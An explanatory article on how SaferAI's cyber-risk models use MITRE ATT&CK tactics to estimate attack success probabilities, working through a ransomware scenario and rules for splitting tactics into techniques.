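# Estimating Attack Success with MITRE ATT&amp;CK: Tactics, Techniques and How Finely to Split Them

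## What ATT&amp;CK is and what an attack success probability means

MITRE ATT&CK is a free public catalogue of how attackers break into computer networks and what they do once inside. The name stands for Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge. MITRE, which publishes it, runs federally funded research centres in the United States. Security teams mostly use the catalogue to work out which kinds of attack their defences would catch. Risk analysts treat its entries as the steps of an attack, estimate an attacker's chance of getting through each step, and combine those chances into one probability of success for the whole attack.

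SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, published nine models of this kind in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) aims to estimate how much AI tools add to the damage from cyber attacks, which first requires an estimate of the risk without AI. One of the nine models covers ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. In that model, a moderately skilled gang (the third of five levels on the research institute RAND's scale of operational capacity) breaks into a small company through a flaw in an internet-facing application. The gang steals data and encrypts files, then uses both to press the company to pay.

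MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 for a research project called FMX, in which one team imitated known attackers on a live part of MITRE's corporate network while another tried to detect them. Both teams needed a common list of what real attackers do. According to Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, the project's main measure was "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" The public version appeared in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics, and covered Windows networks. By 2020 ATT&CK also covered Macs, Linux machines, phones, cloud services and industrial control systems. ATT&CK's origin matters when attaching probabilities to its entries because MITRE chose a level of detail that lets defenders match each action to a way of detecting or blocking it, without requiring that an expert be able to say how often the action succeeds.

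### How the catalogue works

A tactic is a goal that an attacker has at some stage of an attack, such as stealing passwords, which ATT&amp;CK calls Credential Access. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes tactics as the "why" of an action. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as dumping stored credentials out of the operating system. Attackers can dump credentials from several places, and doing so from each place is a separate sub-technique. One of these places is the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. A procedure is what a particular attacker did in a particular case, such as using the Windows scripting tool PowerShell to inject code into LSASS and scrape the passwords out. A procedure can involve several techniques, as this one does.

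Every technique has a code, such as T1190, and a sub-technique's code adds a dot and three digits. Some techniques serve more than one tactic. An attacker who schedules a task on a machine may want to keep a foothold there or to gain higher permissions, so ATT&CK lists the technique under both tactics.

ATT&CK's levels are less uniform than their codes make them look. MITRE added sub-techniques only in 2020, to make techniques more similar in breadth. Strom and colleagues explain that some techniques had been very broad while others described one narrow behaviour. Some techniques still have no sub-techniques because they don't divide naturally.

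MITRE's *C0018* (2023) describes a ransomware intrusion by unidentified attackers in February and March 2022. They got in through VMware gateways (servers that let people reach a company's internal systems from outside) by exploiting the Log4Shell flaws in a widely used piece of logging software. About a month later they encrypted the victim's files with AvosLocker ransomware. MITRE lists 18 techniques for the case, and six of them are enough to outline it.

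| What the attackers did | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited the vulnerable gateways | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Initial Access |
| Ran encoded PowerShell scripts | PowerShell (T1059.001) | Execution |
| Scanned the network | Network Service Discovery (T1046) | Discovery |
| Opened remote-desktop connections | Remote Desktop Protocol (T1021.001) | Lateral Movement |
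| Controlled their tools over web traffic | Web Protocols (T1071.001) | Command and Control |
| Encrypted files with AvosLocker | Data Encrypted for Impact (T1486) | Impact |

### Fourteen tactics or fifteen

The 2025 risk models by Murray and colleagues use a list of 14 tactics, but the current release of ATT&CK, version 20 of 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Phones and industrial control systems have separate catalogues with 12 tactics each.

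Version 19 added the fifteenth tactic on 28 April 2026 by splitting Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April. Stealth covers hiding and passing for normal activity. Defense Impairment covers breaking the security tools so that, in MITRE's description, defenders can no longer see or trust what is happening. The other thirteen tactics kept their names. Stealth also kept Defense Evasion's old code, TA0005, so a search for that code now returns only part of what it used to cover. MITRE's *Version History* shows version 18 in force from 28 October 2025 to 27 April 2026, so SaferAI's list was up to date when the models came out.

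MITRE has redrawn the tactics before. Collection was part of Exfiltration, the theft of data, until MITRE decided that gathering data and removing it were distinct actions that defenders could detect at different times. MITRE added Impact in 2019. Until then, the catalogue had concentrated on spying and had no tactic for ransomware or disk-wiping. The number of steps in a tactic-level model therefore depends partly on which year's catalogue it uses. For the same attack, an estimator would give one probability for evading defences under the 2025 list but two under the 2026 list, and their product may not equal the original estimate.

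### What the catalogue leaves out

ATT&CK contains no success rates. The page for a technique lists groups that have used it and describes how they did so, but it doesn't show how many times they tried or how often they failed. MITRE draws the material largely from public incident reports, with some additions from security researchers who test new attack methods. Strom and colleagues note that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, so the catalogue leans towards intrusions that somebody noticed and chose to write up.

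MITRE warns that ATT&CK's tactics have no order, although its chart sets them side by side and it is natural to read them from left to right as the stages of an attack. It also warns that a single intrusion may not include every tactic. Murray and colleagues add that an attacker may use the same tactic more than once, moving from machine to machine, looking around, then moving again.

It can be hard to tell which tactics an attacker skipped. MITRE's page on the AvosLocker case lists no techniques under Exfiltration, perhaps because the attackers stole no data, or perhaps because nobody found out. The page also lists none under Credential Access, although it records that the attackers ran Mimikatz, a well-known tool for extracting passwords. A missing tactic may only mean that the published accounts lacked detail about that part of the attack.

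Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain does have a fixed order. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (packing malicious code into something deliverable, such as a document), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The attacker must complete every phase to reach the goal, so a defence that blocks any one of them stops the attack. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain* still presents the phases as steps an adversary must complete.

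The Kill Chain describes in detail how an attacker gets in, but covers what happens afterwards only briefly. Discovery, Lateral Movement and Impact in the AvosLocker case would all fall into its seventh phase. Murray and colleagues chose ATT&CK instead because its larger set of tactics can describe both a beginner's attack of a few steps and a long operation by a state. They then assumed, as a first approximation, that the attacker must succeed at every tactic in the model. The Kill Chain has the same rule, but ATT&CK does not, so an analyst who uses ATT&CK this way has to justify the rule separately for each attack.

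### One attempt, one target

An attack success probability is the chance that one attempt by a specified attacker against a specified kind of target reaches its final goal. It depends on both the attacker and the target. Flavio Costa, who described the AvosLocker case on the blog of Cisco's Talos security group, reports that the victim's security products detected several events during that month but the security team did not review them. Reviewing them could have prevented the ransomware. The same attackers with the same tools might well have failed against a company that read its alerts. Analysts therefore begin by fixing a scenario, which is a specific combination of attacker, target and kind of attack.

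An attack's success probability also depends on which goal counts as success. A ransomware gang may encrypt the files but never receive a payment, so "the files are encrypted" and "the victim pays" have different probabilities.

Success probability is one of four quantities in SaferAI's models. The others are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, and the damage from a successful attack. Some invented figures show how they fit together. Suppose 20 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim $200,000. That comes to 1,000 attempts, 50 successes and $10 million in yearly damage. If the gangs doubled their attempts and their success rate fell by half, the damage would still be $10 million. (Multiplying averages is a shortcut. If the busiest gangs are also the most skilled, it gives too low a total.)

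Older risk language combines some of these. Isles and Rosenzweig (2021), in *Enterprise Cybersecurity Measurement*, use the usual scheme, where risk depends on likelihood and impact, and likelihood depends on threat and vulnerability. Likelihood here is the chance that harm happens at all, which includes the chance that anyone attacks. A badly defended company that no gang ever notices has a likelihood near zero, even though its attack success probability could be 90%.

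The success probability also depends on where an attempt begins. Suppose a gang scans 10,000 servers, finds 100 with a certain flaw, attacks those, and gets into 50. Its success rate is 50% if an attempt starts with the attack and 0.5% if it starts with the scan. Both are correct, and both give the same yearly number of break-ins if attempts are counted from the same point as the success rate. Murray and colleagues sometimes treat preparation as already complete when the attempt begins. In that case, a gang that never finishes preparing lowers the number of attempts but does not change the success probability.

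A campaign of many attacks can be almost certain to succeed at least once even when each attack will probably fail. A gang with a 5% chance against each of 100 similar companies can expect about five victims, and if the outcomes are independent, its chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. MITRE uses the word "campaign" more broadly, listing the AvosLocker intrusion under "Campaigns" even though it had a single victim.

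Repeated attempts against one target are also a campaign, but the formula is less reliable there because both sides learn. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one attacker over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and, while studying the attempt, discover a previously unknown exploit. In March the attacker reuses the exploit with new packaging and a new delivery route, and gets past the defences that had worked at those phases, though not past all of them. By June the defenders have protection in place from weaponization through to command and control, so the attacker's chance of success is no longer what it was in December.

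### Multiplying the steps

A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that gangs of one kind make 100 attempts on companies of one kind. In 40 of the attempts the gang gets into the network. In 20 of those 40 it spreads to the servers that matter, and in 15 of those 20 it encrypts them. Each step probability counts only the attempts that survived the steps before it:

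- getting in: 40 / 100 = 0.40
- spreading, given entry: 20 / 40 = 0.50
- encrypting, given entry and spread: 15 / 20 = 0.75

Multiplying them gives 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.15, which is the 15 attempts in 100 that went all the way. The general form for steps A, B and C is the product rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule holds whether or not the steps influence one another, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. In practice, people get this wrong by leaving the condition out of a question. An expert asked how often gangs of this kind could spread through such a network, with no mention that they have already broken in, may answer 0.30. For gangs that got in, the figure was 0.50, probably because they are more skilled than average or their victims are more careless. Using 0.30 instead lowers the product from 0.15 to 0.09, a drop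 of two fifths.

Because the step probabilities are multiplied, the total can never exceed the smallest of them, here 0.40. If a defender halves any one of them while the others stay the same, the total halves too. ATT&CK does not put the steps in order, so the analyst must choose an order and keep to it. The probability of spreading given stolen passwords is a different quantity from the probability of stealing passwords given spread, and a model that mixes the two orders will not generally give the probability of the whole attack.

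If analysts had a real list of those 100 attempts, they could count the 15 successes and would not need the three steps. No such list exists for moderately skilled ransomware gangs attacking small companies, or for the other attacks that SaferAI modelled. Most public evidence is like the AvosLocker case, a documented success with no count of similar attempts that failed. Many failures leave at most a line in an unpublished log. Records of successes are also incomplete because, as Isles and Rosenzweig point out, victims may not report a loss or its full extent. Evidence about single steps is easier to get, because a security firm can test whether a known exploit works on a given system without waiting for a gang to attack. Analysts split the attack into steps so that they can use this evidence, and they ask experts about the steps for which they have none.

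## Multiplying tactics into one probability

SaferAI's procedure starts by choosing scenarios. Murray and colleagues placed attackers on RAND's scale, which runs from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). For targets, they grouped the critical sectors on official US and British lists, such as finance, health care and energy, into four types. For kinds of attack, they started from a list compiled from real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks. They reworked that list because some entries, such as phishing, are single steps and not whole attacks.

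Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper on the general method. SaferAI cut these to nine by favouring attacks that have often happened and dropping near-duplicates and implausible pairings, such as a hobbyist attacking the power grid. The team also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so an average over the nine would be a poor guide to cyber crime in general.

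| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Small and medium-sized businesses, regional banks | Phishing, then changing the payment details on a genuine invoice |
| 2 | OC2 | Smaller organisations with sensitive data, such as law firms | Logging in with bought passwords, stealing data and threatening to publish it |
| 3 | OC2 | Small and medium-sized businesses | Phishing to plant password-stealing software, then selling the access |
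| 4 | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails, sometimes for ransom |
| 5 | OC3 | Company with 75 to 250 employees | Exploiting an internet-facing application, stealing data and encrypting files |
| 6 | OC3 | Company with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Same attack as scenario 5 |
| 7 | OC4 | Regional electricity distributor | Crossing from the office network into the control systems to cut power |
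| 8 | OC4 | Multi-state electricity utility | Same kind of attack as scenario 7 |
| 9 | OC5 | Large aerospace and weapons contractor | Stealing designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

Scenarios 5 and 6 differ in the victim's size and defences, as do scenarios 7 and 8. Murray and colleagues paired them to see whether AI would let attackers move up to larger, better-defended targets.

In Scenario 5, the ransomware model, the attackers are a gang of about ten people with about $1 million to spend. They are affiliates of a larger criminal group, which supplies the ransomware and a website for leaking stolen files, and takes roughly 20% of each ransom. They get in through known flaws that the victim has not yet patched. The victim has revenue of $10 million to $50 million a year and needs its computers to operate, as a logistics firm or a retailer does.

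### Why not model one network

One way to model this attack is to draw a typical small company's network and work out every route through it. Security analysts call a diagram of these routes an attack tree. It starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the different series of steps that lead to it.

Murray and colleagues decided against an attack tree. They wanted to know how much AI helps attackers against many kinds of network, which a single example can't show. Data about particular network layouts is also scarce. A detailed tree needs so many probabilities, each depending on earlier ones, that it might be impossible to ask experts for all of them. With that many numbers and so little data, the model would also risk overfitting, or matching the quirks of a few known cases and missing the general pattern.

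These objections are strong for someone estimating risk across thousands of companies. But a single company assessing its own risk has one particular network and can hire people to attack it as a test, so the number of questions is the only serious obstacle left.

Working with tactics keeps the model to at most 14 probabilities, but each one is an average over many different companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang can spread through the network at 90% of companies with one open network and at 40% of companies that have divided theirs into sections. If the two kinds are equally common, the tactic-level probability is 65%, which is correct for the group as a whole but too low for companies with open networks and too high for those with divided ones. The expert also has to do this averaging in their head.

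### Which tactics to keep

Murray and colleagues kept a tactic from the 2025 list of 14 only if they could find a clear way for failure there to end the attack. The companion paper adds that a model should leave out steps that only help the attacker and steps whose failure another step already covers. It also advises against including steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path, since a plain product of probabilities can't represent branches.

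The ransomware model omits Persistence, Credential Access and Defense Evasion. It includes the other eleven tactics, with Reconnaissance and Resource Development set to 100%.

Persistence means keeping a foothold that survives a reboot or a changed password. Murray and colleagues cite a 2022 report by Coveware, a firm that helps ransomware victims, in which 82% of the attacks it saw included Persistence. That figure doesn't show whether the attackers needed it. Huntress, a security company, put the average time to ransom at about 17 hours, and a gang that finishes within a day may never have to survive a reboot. Murray and colleagues weren't sure whether a gang as skilled as theirs would hurry or stay longer and work more quietly. The AvosLocker attackers stayed for about a month and may well have needed Persistence. The model therefore suits quick attacks better than slow ones.

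Murray and colleagues dropped Credential Access partly because they considered it a "nice to have", which is hard to reconcile with their description of it as a cornerstone of ransomware operations. Their better reason is that a separate Credential Access step would have counted password dumping twice. A gang usually needs administrator rights, which it can get by exploiting a flaw or by dumping stored passwords. ATT&CK puts password dumping under Credential Access, but Murray and colleagues moved it into Privilege Escalation.

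Reconnaissance covers scanning for vulnerable companies, and Resource Development covers obtaining exploits, malware and servers. In this model an attempt begins when the gang tries to exploit a vulnerable application it has picked, so both steps have succeeded by definition. Because their probabilities are fixed at 100%, the estimator has to account for differences in preparation at Initial Access, where a gang with a more reliable exploit should have a better chance.

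Another reason to keep preparation out of the product is that many attempts can share it. In scenario 3, one round of preparation serves a campaign of hundreds or thousands of phishing emails. If an analyst multiplied the chance of good preparation into each email's chance of success and then treated the emails as separate attempts, they would be counting one preparation failure as thousands of independent ones.

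### Nine steps down to 6.4%

The table below gives the estimates for the ransomware model without AI help. Murray and colleagues think there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below the low figure and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one. The last column shows the running product of the likely values from the top row down.

| Tactic | What the gang must do | Low | Likely | High | Running product |
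|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find a vulnerable company | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Resource Development | Obtain exploits, malware and servers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Initial Access | Exploit the vulnerable application | 25% | 60% | 90% | 60.0% |
| Execution | Run its own code on the victim's machines | 20% | 50% | 90% | 30.0% |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% | 21.0% |
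| Discovery | Find the important servers, files and backups | 70% | 85% | 95% | 17.9% |
| Lateral Movement | Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% | 11.6% |
| Collection | Gather files worth stealing | 75% | 90% | 95% | 10.4% |
| Command and Control | Stay in contact with its malware | 80% | 90% | 100% | 9.4% |
| Exfiltration | Send the stolen files out | 70% | 85% | 90% | 8.0% |
| Impact | Encrypt the files and disrupt the company | 60% | 80% | 90% | 6.4% |

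Written out, the calculation is:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064

About one attempt in sixteen succeeds, although the gang has at least an even chance at every step. Nine steps at 74% each would give about the same result. Because each added step lowers the total, the choice of which tactics to include matters as much as the exact probability assigned to each. For example, one extra step at 90% would bring the total down to 5.8%.

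Multiplying the nine low values gives 0.1%, and the nine high ones give 43%. Every step would have to be at its extreme at the same time to produce either result, so these are not 5% and 95% limits for the whole attack. The 6.4% is a quick calculation from the likely values, separate from the simulation Murray and colleagues ran to combine the ranges.

Execution has the lowest value, 50%, because the gang must run its code on several machines, where antivirus software or other monitoring may notice it. Murray and colleagues chose 70% for Privilege Escalation partly because few companies of this size protect accounts with a second login step (34% of medium-sized companies by their figures, compared with 87% of large ones). Discovery and Collection are easier because a gang with administrator rights can search the network and read most of the files on it. The Exfiltration value mainly reflects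 that small companies seldom check what data leaves their network.

These reasons describe a weaker victim than the scenario does. Murray and colleagues define the target as a company that does the fundamentals of security well and stops most common attacks, but they often explain the numbers by citing undivided networks, slow patching and security alerts that too few people read. An expert who took the definition literally could reasonably give lower values for several steps.

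The table has one row per tactic, however often the gang uses it. Lateral Movement might involve five moves between machines, and Murray and colleagues ask for the chance that the whole series succeeds. Suppose the first move has an 80% chance and each later one 95%, because the gang can reuse a method that worked. The whole series then has a 65% chance (0.80 × 0.95⁴). An expert who pictures only the first move will overestimate this at 80%, and one who uses 80% for all five moves will underestimate it at 33% by ignoring what the gang has learned. Murray and colleagues admit that asking about the whole series makes the question harder and may make the answers worse, but they accepted that in order to ask fewer questions.

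### Counting the same failure twice

Defense Evasion is the most important of the dropped tactics, because the attack ends if the company notices the gang and throws it out. Murray and colleagues call evasion critical against a well-defended small business, but they left it out because other steps already include it. For example, the gang fails at Execution when antivirus software blocks its program, and at Lateral Movement when the security team catches it moving around the network.

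Multiplying in Defense Evasion as well can count the same failures twice. Suppose 100 gangs have broken in and antivirus software stops 50 of them from running their code. An expert gives Execution a 50% chance of success. Asked separately about Defense Evasion, the expert thinks of the same 50 gangs and says 50% again. The product is 25%, although 50 of the 100 gangs got through.

The product rule allows a Defense Evasion step if its probability is the chance of evading the defences given success at every other step. A gang that has already stolen and encrypted the files has evidently not been stopped, so that chance is 100% and including it changes nothing. But few people asked for this probability would understand it that way. If an expert thinking of gangs in general answered 70%, the total for the ransomware model would fall from 6.4% to 4.5%.

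Leaving evasion out is also risky, because the total is then right only if the estimators accounted for detection in the other steps. They clearly did so in several. Under Lateral Movement, for instance, Murray and colleagues cite data from the security company Barracuda, which spotted 44% of ransomware attacks by their movement between machines.

Murray and colleagues also considered seven evasion techniques individually. They assigned three, which disguise or hide malicious code, mainly to Execution. They judged the other four non-essential and left them out: disabling security software, deleting logs, changing company-wide security settings, and checking whether the malware is running in a researcher's test environment. Leaving out the disabling of security software is doubtful. They justify keeping Privilege Escalation partly on the ground that a gang without administrator rights may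 be unable to disable security tools, which suggests that disabling them matters.

By the same reasoning, an analyst using the 2026 catalogue would drop Stealth and Defense Impairment, the two tactics that replaced Defense Evasion, and the total would stay at 6.4%.

The nine steps they kept may still include some double counting. They lowered the value for Lateral Movement because an isolated backup server can keep the gang from reaching everything it needs, and then tried not to count backups again under Impact. Even so, they based the low value for Impact, 60%, on a report that 58% of backups fail when companies try to restore from them. The report also measures something different, since a company with perfect backups can still have all its files encrypted. Good backups only make recovery cheaper and weaken the gang's threat.

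Command and Control is a clearer case. Murray and colleagues ask for each probability on the condition that the previous tactic in the list succeeded, which here is Collection. A gang normally has to be in contact with the machines inside a network already to search it and gather files. Given that it has collected the files, the chance that it has working communications should therefore be close to 100%, unless the company cuts the connection before the files leave. The reasons given for the 90% are about whether a small company would block the malware's traffic in the first place, but a gang whose traffic was blocked would mostly have failed at the earlier steps too. Setting Command and Control to 100% would raise the total to 7.1%, a small change next to the uncertainty in the other steps, but the same mistake in a step with a likely value of 50% would halve the answer.

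### Keeping the ransom payment apart

Murray and colleagues give a tenth probability, a 30% chance that the victim pays, with a range from 15% to 50%. ATT&CK lists extortion under Impact as Financial Theft (T1657), but they separated it from the rest of the tactic because they thought AI might help with the negotiations. The 6.4% excludes the probability of payment, and including it would give a 1.9% chance that an attempt ends in a payment.

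They kept payment separate because most of the damage doesn't depend on it. They estimate that recovery costs a company of this size about $650,000 in downtime, staff time and equipment, whether or not it pays. About 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is about $550,000, so the average ransom per successful attack is $165,000 and the total damage per successful attack is $815,000.

In the model, 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year, and about 128 of the 2,000 attempts succeed. At $815,000 per success, the annual cost is roughly $104 million. Murray and colleagues round the cost per success to $0.8 million and get $102 million. If only paid ransoms counted as successes, there would be about 38 a year, and the total would leave out some $58 million in recovery costs at the 90 companies that refused to pay.

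An analyst could also make the opposite mistake by using the 1.9% with the $165,000 average ransom, which would apply the 30% twice and cut the estimate of ransom payments from $21 million a year to $6 million. This mistake is a real risk because the paper handles payment in two ways. In the estimates for attackers with AI help, the chance of payment and the size of the ransom are separate factors, and the most likely ransom is about $627,000, apparently the amount for victims who pay.

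The 30% is uncertain. It comes mainly from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. It is the share of negotiations that end in payment, so it leaves out companies that never negotiate. Murray and colleagues also found a survey by the security company Sophos in which 56% of victims paid and got their data back. They preferred the lower number, partly because Sophos may have asked companies about their worst incident.

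### What yes-or-no success leaves out

The model treats each tactic as either succeeding or failing, but real attacks often succeed only partly. A gang may find the file server but miss the backups, or copy half of the files before the company cuts the connection. An expert who gives Discovery an 85% chance of success has to decide how much the gang must find for the tactic to count as successful, and two experts who agree on the gang's skill may set different thresholds.

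Murray and colleagues give the example of a gang that succeeds at Initial Access but leaks information that could identify it. The attack is now less likely to stay hidden and may cost the victim more or less to clean up. The model's later probabilities depend only on whether the earlier step succeeded, so they are the same after a clumsy entry as after a clean one. The team suggests that later models should represent these links directly.

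The rule matters most at the end of the attack. Murray and colleagues chose double extortion, in which the gang both steals and encrypts files, so a gang that does only one counts as having failed. Leaving out Collection and Exfiltration and keeping the other values gives a product of 8.4%, which implies that about 2 attempts in 100, or roughly 39 attacks a year, end with encrypted files but no theft. Those companies would still have to recover their systems, yet the model assigns them no damage. Another 1.6 attempts in 100 fail only at Impact, after the gang has taken the data, which it can still threaten to publish.

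Ransomware attacks without data theft are common enough to matter. Ghost, one of the two groups that Murray and colleagues give as historical examples for this scenario, often claims to have stolen data but seldom takes much, so many of its attacks would count as failures under the model's rule. The AvosLocker intrusion would also count as a failure if the attackers really stole nothing, even though they encrypted the victim's files. Anyone comparing the 6.4% with records of ransomware incidents has to remove the cases without theft first, or use the 8.4% instead.

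Steps that help but aren't necessary cause a different problem. Suppose a gang installs a back door in 80% of its attempts. With one, it completes the rest of the attack 70% of the time, and without one 40% of the time. Its overall chance of success is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.40, or 64%. A model that treats the back door as a required step gives 56%, because it leaves out the attempts that succeed without one. A model that drops the step gives the right answer only if the experts estimating the remaining steps assume the usual mix of attempts with and without a back door. If they assume there is no back door, they will answer 40%. Murray and colleagues dropped Persistence, so the estimators in their model must include its benefit in the other steps, just as they must include the benefit of good preparation.

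## Splitting a tactic into techniques

Each step in the ransomware model is a whole tactic, and most tactics offer an attacker several techniques. Privilege Escalation, for example, covers both exploiting a flaw and dumping stored passwords. An analyst who estimates these techniques separately needs a rule for combining them into one probability. Murray and colleagues use three rules, which the table applies to technique A, with a 50% chance of success, and technique B, with a 40% chance.

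| Rule | When it applies | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both | P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.50 × 0.40 = 20% |
| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | 0.50 + 0.40 − 0.20 = 70% |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | w × P(A) + (1 − w) × P(B) | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 45% |

In the AND row, 40% is the chance that B succeeds once A has succeeded. In the other rows, it is B's chance of success on its own. The OR result assumes the two techniques are independent. In the CHOICE formula, w is the chance that the attacker picks A, here one half.

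The ransomware model puts Privilege Escalation at 70%, which happens to match the OR result. If the same two techniques were combined with CHOICE, the estimate for the whole attack would drop from 6.4% to 4.1%, and with AND to 1.8%. An analyst with good estimates for both techniques can therefore still get a bad total by choosing the wrong rule.

### When one defence stops both

Suppose technique A would work at 50 out of 100 companies and technique B at 40. If the techniques are independent, B works at 20 of the 50 companies where A works and at 20 of the 50 where A fails, so at least one technique works at 70 companies.

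Now suppose the same security team has to catch both techniques, and the 40 companies that miss B are all among the 50 that miss A. Having B as a fallback then doesn't help the gang, so the OR probability is 50%.

Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose half of the companies watch their networks closely, and A works 20% of the time there and B 16%. At the other half, A works 80% of the time and B 64%. The averages are still 50% and 40%, but OR gives 33% at the watchful companies and 93% at the careless ones, which averages to 63%. Murray and colleagues give their OR formula for independent techniques, so it will usually overestimate success when two techniques face the same antivirus software.

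The opposite can happen when techniques work on different victims. If A works only on Windows servers and B only on Linux servers, and each company has only one kind, no company is open to both, so OR gives 90%.

The success rate under CHOICE depends on how well the attacker picks a technique. A gang that always uses A succeeds half the time. A gang that can tell from outside which technique will work at each company succeeds 70% of the time in the independent case, the same as under OR, while trying only one technique per company. Giving each technique equal odds assumes that the gang picks blindly, which is a strange assumption for a skilled gang.

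### What a longer list does to the total

Adding a required technique, like adding a tactic, lowers the total unless the technique is certain to succeed. Suppose an expert puts a tactic at 70%, and an analyst splits it into three required techniques. Each technique would need to be about 89% for the product to stay at 70%. If the expert gives each one a seemingly generous 80%, the tactic falls to 51%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about the attack.

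Each alternative technique added under OR raises the estimated chance that the tactic succeeds. If technique A has a 50% chance of success, B has 40% and three others have 10% each, all independent, the combined chance is 78%. An analyst who lists only A and B gets 70%, and one who lists only A gets 50%. People usually list techniques from published incidents, so some alternatives will be missing and the estimate will tend to be too low. One remedy is to add a branch for "any other way", but an expert then has to estimate the chance of success for methods nobody has named.

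Under CHOICE, adding an option can raise or lower the total. For example, adding a 40% technique to a 50% one lowers the total to 45% if the gang picks at random, but changes nothing if the gang always picks the better one.

### SaferAI's four rules

Murray and colleagues use four rules to decide which tactics to split. One rule, AI relevance, is to split a tactic when tests of AI ability would measure its techniques differently. They estimate how much AI helps attackers by tying each step to an AI model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They use Cybench, a set of 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, for steps that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities, for steps that involve exploiting software. If a tactic's techniques call for different skills, one benchmark score can't represent all of them.

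They also add only techniques that are essential to the scenario, because they consider many of ATT&CK's numerous techniques redundant or specific to particular circumstances. This works well for required techniques, since a step the attacker can skip doesn't belong in a product, but badly for alternatives. When there are five ways in, none is essential, so an analyst who follows the rule strictly may delete all but one or two and bias the OR result down.

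A split should also support good estimation. When nobody knows how an attacker would proceed, Murray and colleagues stay at the tactic level, because a detailed breakdown would be speculation and could overfit the few public cases.

The remaining rule is not to split a tactic that almost always succeeds, because it isn't a bottleneck and more detail could hardly change the result. In the ransomware model, Collection has a 90% chance of success, and raising that to 100% would lift the total only from 6.4% to 7.1%. Raising Execution from 50% to 100% would lift it to 12.8%. But this shows only that the total couldn't rise much. If the true value for Collection were 60%, the total would fall by a third, to 4.3%. The rule is therefore safe only when there is good evidence for the high value.

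Splitting also takes more of the experts' time. For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues needed 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate came with a range and a written reason, and the experts then did a second round. Every extra technique would add five estimates per round. To save effort, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about AI's effect on any step whose probability of success was already 85% or more.

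### One split in the ransomware model

The ransomware model leaves nearly all tactics unsplit. Discovery, Collection, Command and Control, and Exfiltration are each estimated at 85% or 90%, which is too high to justify splitting them under the bottleneck rule. Initial Access can't be split because the scenario specifies one technique, exploiting a public-facing application (T1190).

Execution is a harder case. It has the lowest estimate of the nine steps, so the bottleneck rule alone would make it the best candidate for splitting. It stayed whole, presumably because the other rules favored keeping it whole. A gang can run its code in many ways, few of them essential, and much the same tests would measure an AI model's skill at any of them. Privilege Escalation, at 70%, also stayed whole despite having at least two clear alternatives, so the experts had to combine them in their heads.

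The exception is Impact, where the AI relevance rule explains why Murray and colleagues separated extortion (T1657) from encryption. Encrypting a company's machines takes system administration skills, while extortion depends on persuasion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no benchmark for social engineering, so they had to judge AI's help with extortion from scores on hacking tasks.

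They also ran the estimates with language models playing cybersecurity experts. These simulated experts rated AI's help with extortion as minimal to marginal at every ability level, on the grounds that payment depends mostly on the victim's finances, backups, insurer and policies. They also saw little room for AI to improve encryption, because the baseline was already high and the usual obstacles were offline backups and a good response by the victim. If Impact had been a single step at 24% (0.80 × 0.30), an estimator would have had to weigh both sets of reasons in one number.

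### Why attacks by states stay at the tactic level

For OC4 and OC5 scenarios, Murray and colleagues prefer to model phases such as Initial Access as a whole because the methods are often unknown or vary widely. A state that wants designs from an aerospace contractor might use a flaw that nobody else has discovered, go through a supplier, or recruit an employee.

Suppose an analyst lists two known routes into the contractor, with chances of 30% and 20%. Combining them with OR gives 44%. If the state also has an unlisted route with a 40% chance, the true figure is 66%. An expert who estimates Initial Access as a whole doesn't know about that route either, but can allow for it by considering how often such attackers have got into similar targets by any means.

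A tactic-level estimate doesn't help a defender choose between, say, better patching and closer checks on suppliers. A technique-level model would allow that comparison, but for an attacker whose methods are mostly unknown, the result would largely reflect which routes the analyst happened to think of.

### Attack trees and attack graphs

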